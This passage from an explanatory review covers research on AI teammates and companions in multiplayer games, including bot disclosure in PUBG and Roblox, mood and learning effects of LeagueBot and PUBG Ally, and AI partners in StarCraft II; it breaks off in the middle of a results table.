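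A study by Wehbe, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, used deception and avoided the direct comparison by putting different people in different conditions. The interviews suggested that believing you are playing with humans can improve the experience, although players could not always tell which teammates were human. This supports the 2011 result, but the findings are qualitative and don't show how large the effect is.

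### A labelled companion in Roblox

In a much larger experiment, telling players that their companion was an AI made almost no difference to how quickly they played. Visser, van der Putten and Zohrehvand (2024), in *The Impacts of AI Avatar Appearance and Disclosure on User Motivation*, used a game on Roblox, a platform where people make and play each other's games. Players searched a series of 15 rooms for a hidden object. A third played alone and the rest had an AI companion, but the researchers told only half of those with a companion that it was an AI.

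Among the 72,903 people analysed, those who knew their companion was an AI spent 1.5 seconds less on each room than those who did not (95% interval 0.4 to 2.6 seconds). The difference is statistically significant, but at 0.02 standard deviations it is too small to matter. Visser and colleagues had expected the AI label to reduce motivation and interpreted the faster play as a sign that it had slightly increased it, though players may also hurry because they are bored.

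Having a companion had a bigger effect than knowing it was an AI. People with a companion took 13 seconds longer per room than people playing alone, which the researchers interpreted as lower motivation. However, they left out the 53,099 people who quit during the first room, which could have distorted the comparison. If the game assigned a third of the 126,013 starters to each group, about 59% of people with a companion got past the first room, whether or not they knew it was an AI, compared with 55% of those playing alone. The companion may therefore have kept some less committed players in the game, which would make people with companions look slower as a group.

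Players didn't have to rely on this teammate as they would on one in a MOBA. It walked between preset positions, imitated searching and moved to the next room after the player had found the object. The experiment therefore can't show whether a label changes how much players trust a teammate. The players were also probably young, since about half the game's audience is 13 or under.

### Telling StarCraft II players that an opponent is superhuman

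In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) told some StarCraft II players that their opponent had superhuman abilities, such as performing far more actions per minute than a person. These players learned more than just that their opponent was a machine, so the results don't show what a simple AI label would do.

In one part of the study, Google's Gemini language model simulated novice, intermediate and expert players and generated their ratings. In the other, 32 people played against the researchers' StarCraft II agent. They ranged from newcomers to players in the top 10% of their region in similar games. The researchers randomly chose which of them to tell about the agent's abilities, and some faced a human-level opponent instead.

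The real players rated fairness and trust from 1 to 5 after playing. Here are their average ratings of the superhuman opponent:

| Skill level | Fairness, not told | Fairness, told | Trust, not told | Trust, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
| Intermediate | 4.25 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Expert | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.60 |

At every skill level, players who knew about the opponent's abilities considered it less fair. Novices and experts nevertheless trusted it more, while intermediate players trusted it less. Trust here meant wanting another match or being willing to use the AI's insights to improve, so a player could trust an opponent they considered unfair.

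These averages come from tiny groups, since 32 people split across three skill levels and three conditions leaves an average of between three and four in each. The experts' averages of 4.60 and 3.25 are consistent with groups of five and four people. If so, the gap between them is only about one and a half standard errors. Chance could easily produce a gap like that, or the odd result for intermediate players.

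The simulated players gave much stronger and more uniform answers. With disclosure, simulated experts' trust rose from 1.70 to 4.35 and their fairness ratings from 1.55 to 3.45, whereas real experts' fairness ratings fell. The two fairness results may not conflict, because Chua and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the simulated players' lower scores refer to a superhuman opponent or a human-level one. They acknowledge that the simulated players greatly exaggerated how toxic the opponent seemed.

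The researchers also report that some experienced players treated the disclosed AI as unbeatable and tried to prolong the match rather than win. The paper often discusses real and simulated players together, so it is hard to know how many real people did this. The part the paper calls cooperative also had no game teammate. Instead, simulated users talked to a chatbot, and disclosure raised trust among novices but lowered it among experts.

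A superhuman AI teammate is an advantage, so players who learn they have one have no reason to give up, unlike players facing a superhuman opponent. They may still stop trying because they expect the AI to win anyway. Complaints about fairness would probably come from the other team.

### Can players tell without a label?

Hiding a machine only works if it plays enough like a person. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* with 15 people at Electronic Arts, using an arena game in which two teams of two fight to hold a zone. Participants played against three kinds of AI. One followed a behaviour tree, and another had learned the whole game by reinforcement learning. The third used a language model to choose one of four learned skills for each agent about twice a second: moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone or retreating to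 heal.

Nine people chose the language-model agents as the most human-like, five chose the purely learned agents and one chose the behaviour tree. The researchers report that this differs significantly from an even split ($p = 0.027$, though the counts give about 0.04). The difference mainly reflects how few people chose the behaviour tree, since a nine-to-five split between the other two could easily be chance.

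Playing strength doesn't fully explain which agents people found most human-like. The purely learned agents won 1.1% of their games against the human teams, compared with 13.3% for the behaviour tree, yet five times as many people chose them as the most human-like. Participants mentioned opponents that "adapted their behavior to mine" and used health packs when hurt.

The best agent averaged 2.8 for human-likeness, below the neutral score of 3. Hösch and colleagues suggest that people may have given lower ratings because they knew they were playing against AI. The researchers could have tested this by telling half the participants that some opponents were human. A MOBA teammate would also have to seem human for much longer and respond to typed questions.

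### Unlabelled bots in PUBG

The publisher of PUBG: Battlegrounds added AI opponents to the game without marking them. According to the University of Florida, players knew that some matches had AI opponents but could not tell which opponents were machines. *Interlopers or Catalysts?* followed 3,798 players of the PC version for 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020.

#### How the researchers estimated the effect

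The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how players' habits changed after their first match with bots, then subtracted the change over the same weeks among people who played only all-human matches. If the first group went from 10 matches a month to 16 and the second from 10 to 12, the estimated effect would be four matches a month, because two of the extra six would probably have happened anyway.

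With many players starting at different times, the calculation becomes

$$\log y_{it} = \beta\,AI_{it} + \text{controls} + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is how much player $i$ played in week $t$, and $AI_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 once that player has met bots. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for each player's usual habits, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affected everyone that week. Including $\delta_t$ matters because the pandemic began partway through the period the data covers.

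*Fake it until they make it* (2026), a George Mason University article about the research, reports that people who met bots played 16.7% more games and spent 49.3% more time playing. They also played 8.8% more games with friends and spent 27.7% more time with them. Skilled players showed these gains too.

#### How large was the effect?

The direction of these results is much more certain than their size. Most players had weeks with no games, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers often add 1 to every value before taking logs. The *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* warn that percentages calculated this way can be unreliable. A method designed for counts put the increase at 78% for games and 83% for games with friends, compared with 16.7% and 8.8%.

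The absolute increases are small by either method. Without logarithms, the estimated increase is about a quarter of a game and two and a half minutes per player per week. In the unmatched sample, players who later met bots had averaged about three minutes a week, counting the weeks when they didn't play. "50% more time" is therefore a couple of minutes a week for the average player in this sample, though frequent players may have gained much more.

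The comparison also has a weakness in that players enter the bot group by playing a match, so their first week in it always includes some play. Someone returning after a month away might well keep playing for a few weeks even without bots. The researchers found no difference in trends before the first bot match and no past behaviour that consistently predicted when it would happen, and the results held up after they matched similar players. These checks make the finding more credible, but they can't replace random assignment.

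#### Why might weak opponents help?

The proposed explanation is that beating opponents raises players' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed, so they play more and feel more able to contribute to a team of friends. Ten interviews supported this. One player liked AI matches for rebuilding confidence after a losing streak, and another worried about letting friends down in human-only matches.

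The numerical evidence for this mechanism is weaker. The researchers could not measure confidence directly, so they used the average distance at which players eliminated opponents, since long shots are harder. But weak bots are easier targets, so the distance might increase without any change in confidence. The bots averaged only 2.7 metres, and 92.5% of the players had exceeded that before bots arrived.

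Zhechao Yang, one of the researchers, told George Mason University that obvious bots could make a win feel less valuable. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Every bot was unlabelled during matches, so the effect of hiding the bots can't be separated from the effect of adding them to PUBG, and labelled bots might have worked nearly as well.

#### What follows for teammates

People may play more when they win more and feel responsible for winning. A strong AI teammate could help a player win more, but the player may credit the AI for the wins, particularly if it has ten kills and they have two. An agent trained to help the player achieve their own goals, as in the RLHG study, seems better suited to building the player's confidence.

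This does not mean that games should hide AI teammates. All the players' squadmates in the PUBG matches were human, and a weak teammate, unlike a weak opponent, makes winning harder. Mistaking a bot opponent for a person also does little harm, because the player would try to eliminate either one. With a teammate, the mistake can affect every decision. The player might type a careful plan to an agent that only understands signals, or expect it to notice that they are about to attack.

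### What publishers tell players

PUBG's publisher told players that some matches had bots and offered modes without them. It did not label bots during a match, but players could identify them afterwards from the match records.

In the MOBAs described earlier, players can often tell who is a bot from the mode or the situation. The bots are obvious in a practice mode such as Co-op vs AI, Valve announced the ones in Dota 2's beginner mode, and experienced players evidently notice when a bot replaces someone who has disconnected.

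None of this shows how clearly each game marks bots during play, or whether any publisher puts unannounced bots into ordinary ranked matches. A label would matter most in those matches, because players are competing for rank and expect to play with people.

### Should a game label its AI teammates?

The simplest reason to label machine players is consent. Someone may spend half an hour on a match because they want to play with people, and they can't refuse a machine they don't know about. General notice and a human-only mode, as in PUBG, partly solve this, provided the human-only queue isn't much longer. Researchers who deceive players can explain afterwards, as Visser and colleagues did, but a commercial game that hides its bots indefinitely never gives players that explanation.

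Labels also matter for fair competition. In Tencent's test of JueWu-SL, teams with one agent won 70% of their matches against human teams of the same rank, equivalent to an advantage of about 147 Elo points. The losing players would have reason to object if this cost them rank. A publisher's matching system could make the matches even by counting the agent's strength and finding the team a harder opponent, but this wouldn't satisfy players who want their rank to show how they compare with other people.

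A label can also help players trust a teammate by the right amount. Without one, a player may ignore good calls from a strong agent they take for an ordinary stranger, or follow a weak bot into an ambush because they think it is a person. But "AI" describes both OpenAI Five and a beginner bot, so the word alone is a poor guide. A short description, such as "answers signals but can't read chat", would be more useful.

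However, a label may make people treat a good teammate badly. In the earlier example of calls to fight, if an agent's calls are right 80% of the time, following one raises the chance of winning by an average of 3 percentage points. A player who ignores the call out of prejudice loses that gain. Ong's students were also more willing to sacrifice a teammate they believed was an AI. But players in the RLHG study knew that their teammates were machines and still rated the experience above playing with humans.

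The loss of enjoyment is harder to dismiss, because the 2011 experiment found it. But enjoyment that depends on believing a teammate is human may not last once the player learns that the teammate was a program. Nobody appears to have measured how MOBA players feel after finding out. If many feel cheated, they may start to suspect that their human teammates are programs too.

Games don't need the same disclosure rule for teammates and opponents. A game could identify AI teammates before the match, when players can still adjust to them, and reveal AI opponents only in the match record. Players would know which teammates are AI, while keeping some of the uncertainty about opponents that may make beating a bot satisfying.

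## Can AI teammates and talking companions improve players' mood and learning?

In one study, players were in a much better mood after a match with bots than after a match with human teammates. In another, League of Legends novices found the game less demanding with a voice companion. But the match with bots was also far easier to win, and neither study tested whether players learned anything lasting.

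### Hostile strangers and no time to read

Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplayer Online Battle Arena (MOBA) Games*, cite figures showing that 80% of US players believe fellow players make prejudiced comments and 74% say they have experienced harassment. Players who encounter such behaviour are also much more likely to quit. Publishers respond with chat filters, reports and penalties, which mostly take effect after someone has ruined the match.

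Novices also need to know a lot and have no time to look it up during a match. By September 2025, League had 171 champions, each with its own abilities and best items, which regular updates keep changing. Players who open a guide have to look away from the match while it continues. Friends can answer faster, but novices in the *LeagueBot* study felt guilty about interrupting them. One said of asking repeated questions, "it feels like I'm bothering them".

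### Mood after a match with bots

Wang and colleagues tried to relieve players' bad moods with AI teammates and a small robot that players could talk to after a match. They analysed questionnaires from 111 people, who took part remotely and played either Honor of Kings or League of Legends. Everyone first played a normal match with four human teammates and rated their mood from 1 to 6. They then watched a video of the robot, had a chance to tell it how they felt, and rated their mood again. Afterwards, they repeated the whole procedure with four AI teammates against five AI opponents.

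| Average mood (1 to 6) | Straight after the match | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human teammates | 3.01 | 4.23 |
| AI teammates | 4.61 | 4.31 |

Players' mood was 1.6 points higher after the match with AI teammates than after the match with people, a large difference of about 0.97 standard deviations (calculated from the reported $t(110) = -10.18$). Talking to the robot after the human match raised mood by 1.2 points, or 0.72 standard deviations. Mood was therefore still 0.38 points higher after playing with AI teammates than after playing with people and then talking to the robot ($p = 0.001$, 0.31 standard deviations).

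Talking to the robot after the AI match removed this advantage. Mood fell by 0.3 points ($p = 0.012$, 0.24 standard deviations), to about the same level as after the human match and a talk with the robot. People also felt slightly more distant from the robot the second time. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI teammates had already solved the problem, so the robot's comfort came too late to help.

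#### Did people play with a capable AI teammate?

Wang and colleagues describe MCC's research and JueWu-SL in their introduction, but their participants used the games' standard bot modes. The bots on the player's side were stronger than the opposing bots, which made these matches easier to win.

The 56 people who shared their match results won 80% of their human matches and 96% of their AI matches. By the calculation used earlier for MCC's ratings, 16 more wins per hundred matches could raise average mood by at most $0.16 \times 5 = 0.8$ points, half the actual increase. But players also stood out more in the AI matches. They were named most valuable player in 88% of them, compared with 28% of human matches. They averaged 14.3 kills and 4.0 assists in AI matches and 6.1 kills and 10.8 assists in human matches, so they took part in a similar number of kills but landed 78% of them themselves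 instead of 36%.

The mood result is better evidence that easy matches make players happier than that AI teammates do. A stronger AI teammate might well have made people less happy by taking kills from them. In the RLHG study, for instance, weaker players rated the very strong WuKong agents poorly.

The human match always came first, so practice, relief at being nearly finished or a wish to please the researchers could also have raised the later ratings. Another possible reason is that players in an AI match face no human opponents and cannot lose rank. The study was meant to address hostility, but it did not record whether anyone's teammates had been hostile. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the same weak opponents, varying only the teammates and randomizing the order of the matches.

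#### The robot was a video

Because of COVID-19 restrictions, participants watched a 27-second clip of the robot, a toy called KING-bot, instead of meeting it in person. It congratulated them, told them how important they had been to the battle and advised them to ignore any minor annoyances. They could then speak to it through the questionnaire's web page, but because the clip was recorded, it couldn't respond to what they said.

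No group simply waited for half a minute, so some of the improvement after the human match may have been ordinary recovery from a frustrating game. Praise and reassurance may also suit people better after a bad match than after an easy win. One participant thought the robot was cute and another found it "a bit scary". A third objected to the AI match itself, asking, "Is this an insult to my skills?"

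### A voice companion for League novices

*LeagueBot* describes a companion that gives spoken advice but does not play the game. The player's four teammates are still people, and the player has to carry out the companion's suggestions themselves.

The companion runs as a desktop program next to the game. When a player asks a question aloud, the language model GPT-4.1 can request live data from League, such as the score, the player's gold and the items they have bought. A synthetic voice then reads out the answer. One participant, playing a support champion in the bottom lane, asked what was going on, left the lane on the companion's advice and joined a team fight in the middle. But the live data doesn't include every champion's position or what the team can see, so the companion has less information about an ambush than a human teammate looking at the mini-map.

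Six people tried an early version of the companion, and their complaints led the researchers to change the design. The companion originally spoke up after a period of silence, which startled people during fights, so the researchers made it wait for a question. It also imitated human coaches by encouraging players to decide for themselves. When someone asked which of two items to buy, it answered that both were fine, which doesn't help a beginner who has only a few seconds to choose in the shop. The researchers therefore told it to give a clear recommendation first.

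#### What changed, and what didn't

The main test included 33 novices, each of whom played one normal match with the companion and one without, in random order. They could look things up online in either match. Afterwards, they rated how demanding the match had been and how they had felt (higher scores mean more of each):

| Rating | With companion | Without | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive challenge (planning, remembering, multitasking) | 4.58 | 5.26 | 0.002 |
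| Performative challenge (acting quickly and accurately) | 5.50 | 6.08 | 0.003 |
| Decision-making challenge | 4.44 | 4.50 | 0.862 |
| Tension | 3.61 | 4.08 | 0.043 |
| Enjoyment | 5.21 | 5.13 | 0.724 |

The drops in cognitive and performative challenge are moderate, at 0.58 and 0.56 standard deviations, and fairly convincing. The drop in tension is smaller, at 0.37, and less certain. If the companion had no effect, five independent tests would produce at least one $p$-value this low about a fifth of the time. Participants also knew when they had the companion, and may have expected it to relax them.

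Enjoyment barely changed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.5 points, so the companion could have made the game a little more or less fun. Players won 45% of their matches with it and 55% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers argue that only the companion can explain the changes in ratings, because wins and other results didn't differ significantly. But with 33 matches of each kind, the true win rate with the companion could be anywhere from about 34 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than without it. The random order is a better reason to credit the companion for the changes in ratings.

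#### Encouragement

In interviews, 16 of the 33 participants mentioned the companion's encouragement and 13 mentioned its company. One participant asked the companion whether teammates were sending pings because they were playing badly. It explained the likely reasons and told the participant not to take the pings to heart. When another participant's team was considering surrender, the companion said that they could still recover. The participant voted to continue, the team won, and the participant later called the companion "a really good friend". However, a companion that argues against surrender will also prolong some hopeless matches.

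These stories suggest that a companion could soften hostility without replacing the hostile players. The experiment could not test this properly because the researchers switched off text chat to protect participants from abuse, so the companion had far less hostility to deal with than in an ordinary match.

#### Did anyone learn?

*LeagueBot* doesn't show whether the companion helped players learn, because each person played only one match with it and there was no later test. A novice who finds the game easier with help may be learning quickly, or may be relying on the companion instead of their own memory. To tell the difference, researchers could give a random half of a group of novices the companion for ten matches, then have everyone play five without it. If the half who had the companion played better in those five matches than the other half, they would have learned something from it.

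Several participants described conditions that should help people learn. Twenty-five valued getting information immediately, and 17 liked being able to ask basic questions without embarrassment. One contrasted the companion with a statistics website, which listed popular choices but not the reasons for them.

Most of the human coaches interviewed for *Understanding Game Coaching on Gig Platforms* (2026) did not think AI could replace them, because games change often and real-time play is so complex. One expected AI to give tips that were too general, but 18 LeagueBot participants praised its advice for fitting their situation, which is some evidence against this. The coaches' concern about game updates is better supported. Even though the researchers had given the companion documents on recent additions, it sometimes recommended items that did not exist, a mistake that novices are the least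 able to notice.

#### Distraction

Participants and the companion exchanged an average of 66 turns of conversation in a match of about 26 minutes. If half of those turns were the player's, the player spoke about every 47 seconds. One participant had trouble listening and playing at once, and said the information didn't fully sink in. Others found the answers too long.

Replies usually took a few seconds, but one participant reported waits of more than five and stopped asking before fights. Five seconds is a quarter of the time most macro-strategies take, so an answer that slow could still help a player decide whether to go to the dragon, but not whether to dodge. Players' average kills and assists per death rose from 2.54 to 3.47 with the companion, though this could be chance, so the results showed no obvious harm from distraction.

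### Teammates that talk and fight

A companion that only gives advice can respond slowly without endangering anyone, but a teammate that controls its own character has to keep shooting while it talks. Two shooter games show how developers deal with this.

KRAFTON, the publisher of PUBG: Battlegrounds, released an AI teammate called PUBG Ally as a public test in June 2026. The player and Ally form a team of two on one map, Sanhok, and talk through the microphone. That month NVIDIA, which supplied some of the technology, published *How KRAFTON Built PUBG Ally*, an interview with two of the developers. They describe a system with two layers. A behaviour tree, like the ones in Riot's bots, controls movement, aiming and immediate reactions. A language model with 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, infers what the player wants, plans with them and generates Ally's dialogue.

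When the player asks for a Beryl rifle, for example, a speech recogniser turns the request into text. The language model then calls small tools to check the state of the match, including one that lists nearby items in plain words. It writes a reply, which the speech program reads aloud, and hands the task of fetching the rifle to the behaviour tree. If an enemy opens fire on the way, the tree can make the AI teammate shoot back without waiting for the language model.

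#### Where the delay comes from

The developers tried larger models on remote servers, but replies often took too long for a conversation between squadmates, so they run all three speech and language programs on the player's own computer. The language model has to be small because the game already uses much of the graphics card's memory. This limits what Ally can reason about, which is one reason to keep it to one map. In October 2025, KRAFTON called Ally's delay "extremely low" but didn't give a figure. Wei and colleagues' talking teammate for another shooter had a delay of about 0.6 seconds.

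Dividing the work means Ally's speech and actions can conflict. It might say it is coming, then stay behind a wall because its faster layer has detected an enemy. Keeping speech and action consistent was the hardest technical problem, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* (2026). Players would probably find a sudden retreat even more annoying from a teammate that had said it would come than from a silent one.

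#### What players said

KRAFTON rented whole internet cafés and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with Ally during development. Its team first scored versions of Ally by adding up measures of dialogue and action. Testers ranked the versions quite differently, so the team adjusted the weights of those measures to match what players valued. Judging a teammate from game logs alone can therefore be misleading.

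The most memorable player comments were about Ally's memory. One player asked it to look out for a Beryl in their first match, and in later matches it found one without being asked. Another mentioned their name once and heard Ally use it in the next match. The developers also say that players valued its quick responses. The company chose which comments to pass on, and the interview doesn't compare Ally with a human partner or a silent bot. Still, forty matches per tester is a decent amount of contact, and *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that assessing a lasting companion requires repeated encounters.

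Tencent's Peacekeeper Elite has gone through similar stages on a larger scale. The second version of its AI teammates added memory, and the third let players develop a partner of their own. A promotional account republished by Huanqiu says that 110 million people have used the game's various AI characters, with a peak of 17.7 million in a day. Players exchange about 70 messages per match with them, and nearly 75% turn on their microphones. Tencent also says that the AI teammates greatly increased participation among players who find competition stressful. These figures show that many people are willing to talk to a machine during a match, but they don't measure how players felt afterwards. They also include characters that aren't teammates, such as a guide that explains new game modes.

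The mobile version of Naraka: Bladepoint, an action game in which the last team alive wins, tested another speaking AI teammate. A player quoted in the Taiwanese article *真有遊戲導入 AI 模型了,中國網友分享最新手遊的 AI 隊友體驗心得* asked the AI to take off its armour and hand it over, and it cheerfully agreed, which few human strangers would do.

### Does any MOBA have a speaking teammate?

As of late 2026, no MOBA developer appears to have announced an AI teammate that both controls a hero and holds a spoken conversation, though several announcements could be mistaken for one. At the 2026 Game Developers Conference, Tencent and the chipmaker Qualcomm presented voice technology for Honor of Kings. The session listing, GDC's *Snapdragon, 'Honor of Kings', and Tencent GVoice*, describes speech recognition that runs on the phone and turns players' speech into text, not a teammate that talks back.

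Yan and Zhang, in *Constructing Hybrid-Driven Agents for MOBA through Player Modeling*, propose Honor of Kings agents whose fighting style, tone of voice and tactical talk all fit one personality. They report that their method made agents seem more human, but it is a research framework and they don't describe a release. The esports organisation Gen.G (2026) updated Lumi, its League companion, to react aloud to events in the match. Lumi appears in a game overlay and, like LeagueBot, does not play.

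The shooters' designs would need some changes for a MOBA. Ally listens to one player, whereas a MOBA agent might hear from four people who want different things. Honor of Kings runs on phones, while Ally needs a graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. Many League players distrust strangers who talk a lot, so an agent that sends ordinary signals and speaks only when asked may work better than a chatty one.

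### Company, dependence and other people

Ally's developers designed it to speak unprompted, but LeagueBot's early testers disliked unprompted speech. The difference may lie in the game, since a shooter has long quiet stretches when players search for equipment, or in what the voice says. A warning about an enemy is worth an interruption, unlike, usually, a joke in the middle of a fight. Letting players choose when a teammate may speak would be a simple precaution.

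Speaking teammates can also play badly, and a pleasant voice won't make up for that for long. Huxiu's *AI游戏陪玩，是个伪需求吗？* ("Are AI Gaming Companions a False Need?", 2026) describes how a teammate that misunderstands the player's plan can spoil a match, such as by standing in the way or taking the player's kills.

Emotional dependence is harder to assess, because none of the player studies described here followed people for long enough to see whether it develops. A teammate that knows your name, remembers your favourite weapon and never gets cross is pleasant company, and could be hard to give up for the same reasons. Huxiu reports that Chinese rules in force since July 2026 forbid providers of human-like AI services from aiming to replace social contact or induce emotional dependence. The rules also require providers to remind people, after two hours of continuous use, how long they have been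 using a service. In Huxiu's view, many gaming companions fall into a grey area because the warmth that sets them apart from a strategy guide also creates the risk of dependence.

Whether an AI companion leads players to talk less to people probably depends on what it replaces. One LeagueBot participant normally played alone in silence, so the companion did not replace anyone. Others still preferred friends, who could chat about everyday things and share the experience. But in a two-person mode like Ally's, the AI takes the only place a friend could have taken, and a shy player who always chooses Ally may never find out that some strangers are friendly.

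AI players might also increase contact between human players. After PUBG added unlabelled bot opponents, players teamed up with friends more often, perhaps because they felt more confident. A companion that answers a novice's basic questions might similarly make them less afraid of letting friends down. Peacekeeper Elite encourages contact more directly by letting a player who has to step away hand their character to a human teammate, who directs it by voice until the player returns.

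## What is known about AI partners in real-time strategy games?

A MOBA teammate controls one hero, but an AI partner in an RTS could run its own base and army, or take over half of the player's. Very little research has tested either arrangement with people. In two small StarCraft II studies, people played with such a partner. One measured win rates and the other enjoyment, but neither measured trust. In the other studies, people watched an agent, took its advice or played against it.

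### An ally's army or part of your own

An allied AI has its own base, workers and army, and fights alongside the player. Two people can already play StarCraft II this way in Co-op Missions, where each picks a commander with particular units and abilities (Blizzard, *Legacy of the Void Features*). An AI with delegated control instead directs some of the player's own forces on the player's orders. The closest human equivalent is Archon Mode, in which two people control one base and army together. Co-Optimus' review, *StarCraft II*, recommends Archon Mode for learning unit control from a better player.

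Suppose a player attacks an enemy base with tough roaches in front and fragile, long-range hydralisks behind. Halfway through the fight, an enemy transport drops soldiers next to the player's workers.

If the hydralisks belong to an ally, the ally decides whether they stay or go back to defend, and the player can only ask for help. If the hydralisks leave and the player's roaches die, the ally's choice lost the battle, although the player had chosen an attack that depended on someone else's army.

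If the hydralisks belong to the player, the player may have told the AI to keep them behind the roaches. The AI chooses their targets and positions, but the player can select them and send them home at any time. The player is therefore responsible for the order and for not changing it when the transport arrived, while the AI is responsible for how well it carried out the order. It is hard to tell afterwards who was at fault, because the hydralisks can die from a bad order, a misunderstood order or a badly executed one.

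The ability to intervene also helps only if the player notices the problem in time. If a player checks the hydralisks every 20 seconds and a mistake can be undone for 8 seconds, the player will catch $8/20 = 40\%$ of randomly timed mistakes in time to undo them. If the player has four groups to check in turn, each group is checked every 80 seconds and the player catches only 10%.

### What people notice when they watch an agent

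A player who supervises an AI partner has to know what it is doing. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) studied what people look for when they try to understand an AI player. Ten pairs of students who had experience of StarCraft II but did not study computer science watched a 16-minute replay of the game. The researchers told them that one of the two players was an AI that still had flaws. Both were human professionals, because the researchers had been unable to find an AI that played well enough.

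The pairs could pause, rewind and inspect any building. They talked as they watched and wrote down events they thought were critical to the outcome. They generally believed the story about the AI. One participant said "he must have been programmed to spam".

Participants asked each other 202 questions, of which 148 (73%) were about what was happening or had happened, such as which units a player was building. Only 21 (10%) were about why a player had or hadn't done something, although earlier research on other AI systems had found that "why" questions were the most in demand. Two talkative pairs asked 140 of the questions, but the proportions were almost the same among the other eight pairs (73% and 8%). About half of the "why" questions came after something unexpected happened.

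Fights distracted people from events they considered important. Most pairs listed new bases among the critical events, because a stronger economy supports a larger army, but only one pair noted all eight bases built during the match. The researchers traced nine of the omissions to a distraction, and eight of those distractions were units that were fighting or might soon fight. Pairs also stopped noting scouting once the fighting started, although the players continued to scout.

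The pairs took an average of 34 minutes to get through the 16-minute match. A player can't pause and has their own army to run, so they would probably miss more of what an AI ally does. This suggests that an ally should first announce plain facts, such as a new base or an army leaving, and explain only the moves that the player is unlikely to expect. The study did not test this.

In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), Penney, Dodge and colleagues had professional commentators and a professional player try to make sense of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, which reached the game's top league. Even these experts struggled to understand and judge some of its unconventional behaviour.

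### Do explanations help?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation with 124 students who had no background in AI. StarCraft II offers too many choices for a controlled comparison, so the researchers built a much simpler game. At each decision point, an agent has to attack something in one of four areas of the map. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points if it or its friends take damage. Participants predicted the agent's target at 14 decision points and saw its choice after each prediction.

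The researchers assigned participants to four groups. The control group saw only the game and the agent's choices. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw reward bars instead of saliency maps, and the fourth saw both.

Reward bars divide the score that the agent expects from an action into types. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total score it expects after action $a$ in situation $s$, then

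$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

where $c$ stands for one of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. Suppose the agent expects an attack on a fort to earn 120 points from enemy damage and lose 30 from friendly damage, while an attack on a tank would earn 70 and lose 5. It attacks the fort, because 90 is more than 65. The bars show that it has accepted more harm to its friends in exchange.

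After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group ($p = 0.005$). The reported $F(1,59) = 8.37$ implies a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, assuming the groups were equal in size. People who had seen only one of the explanations did not score significantly higher than the control group.

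The reward bars also helped some participants find a fault in the agent. It predicted penalties for hitting allies even when it was attacking enemies, because it had sometimes hit allies at random during training. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all had seen the bars.

But people who could describe the agent better weren't reliably better at predicting what it would do. At three decision points, those with both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the control group made the most accurate. The information overwhelmed some participants. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, even though they had at least eight minutes per decision.

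A player in a StarCraft II battle might have only a few seconds to take in an explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, and an AI partner could also save the detailed ones for after the match. Their participants only watched, as did the 30 people in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), who saw StarCraft II agents play and then wrote their own explanations of the agents' behavior. Neither study shows whether a player who understands an AI partner better also plays better with it.

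### Fighting beside an AI ally

*Human-AI Cooperation in StarCraft II*, a research poster by Tanksley from Missouri University of Science and Technology, is the closest study to a test of allied control. Thirty-two people each played three rounds of a custom survival scenario, with a different AI partner each time. The human and the AI each controlled one unit. The two units were trapped together in a circle and had to survive as long as possible while more and harder enemies appeared.

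After each round, participants rated how enjoyable the AI was to play with and how responsible it was for the result, among other things. Many did not distinguish between the three AIs in their answers, although the game's records showed a noticeable difference in performance. People also often greatly underestimated how many enemies they and the AI had killed. Tanksley concludes that raw performance may not be the best way to judge a cooperative AI.

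A stronger partner may do little for enjoyment if the player can't tell that it is stronger. But with 32 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in enjoyment. The scenario also left out most of what makes an RTS difficult. There were no bases or workers, and both units were always in the same small area. In a full match, an ally that fails to build an army would be much easier to notice.

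### Giving orders to your own army

*Adaptive Command* comes closest to delegated control. Before a match, the player discusses strategy aloud with a language model, which recommends a ready-made plan. A behaviour tree then issues the commands to carry out the plan. The player can still command any unit directly with the keyboard and mouse.

When the player says something during the match, the system summarises the state of the game and the language model proposes a change. The behaviour tree changes only if the player approves. In the system's notation, where $c$ is the player's instruction, $\hat s$ is the summary and $a_t$ is the latest action, the plan $\pi$ develops as follows:

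$$\pi_{t+1} = \begin{cases} f_{LLM}(\hat s_{t+1}, a_t, c_{t+1}) & \text{if the player gives a new instruction} \\ \pi_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one match, a player said "I want to play a sky army style", and the model suggested two kinds of flying unit. When the player then proposed adding ground troops, the model recommended keeping a small ground force for defence.

This gives the player more authority than players have in Honor of Kings, where the agents choose which calls to follow. But the second line of the formula means the plan stays the same while the player is silent. If a player is too busy fighting to notice that the enemy has switched to aircraft, the language model won't propose a response, although the behaviour tree still reacts to the game as its current plan allows.

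#### Did people win more?

Twelve people each played three matches with the system and three without it, against the game's built-in AI at its "Very Hard" setting. The researchers varied which set of matches came first.

| Players | Win rate without the system | Win rate with it | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
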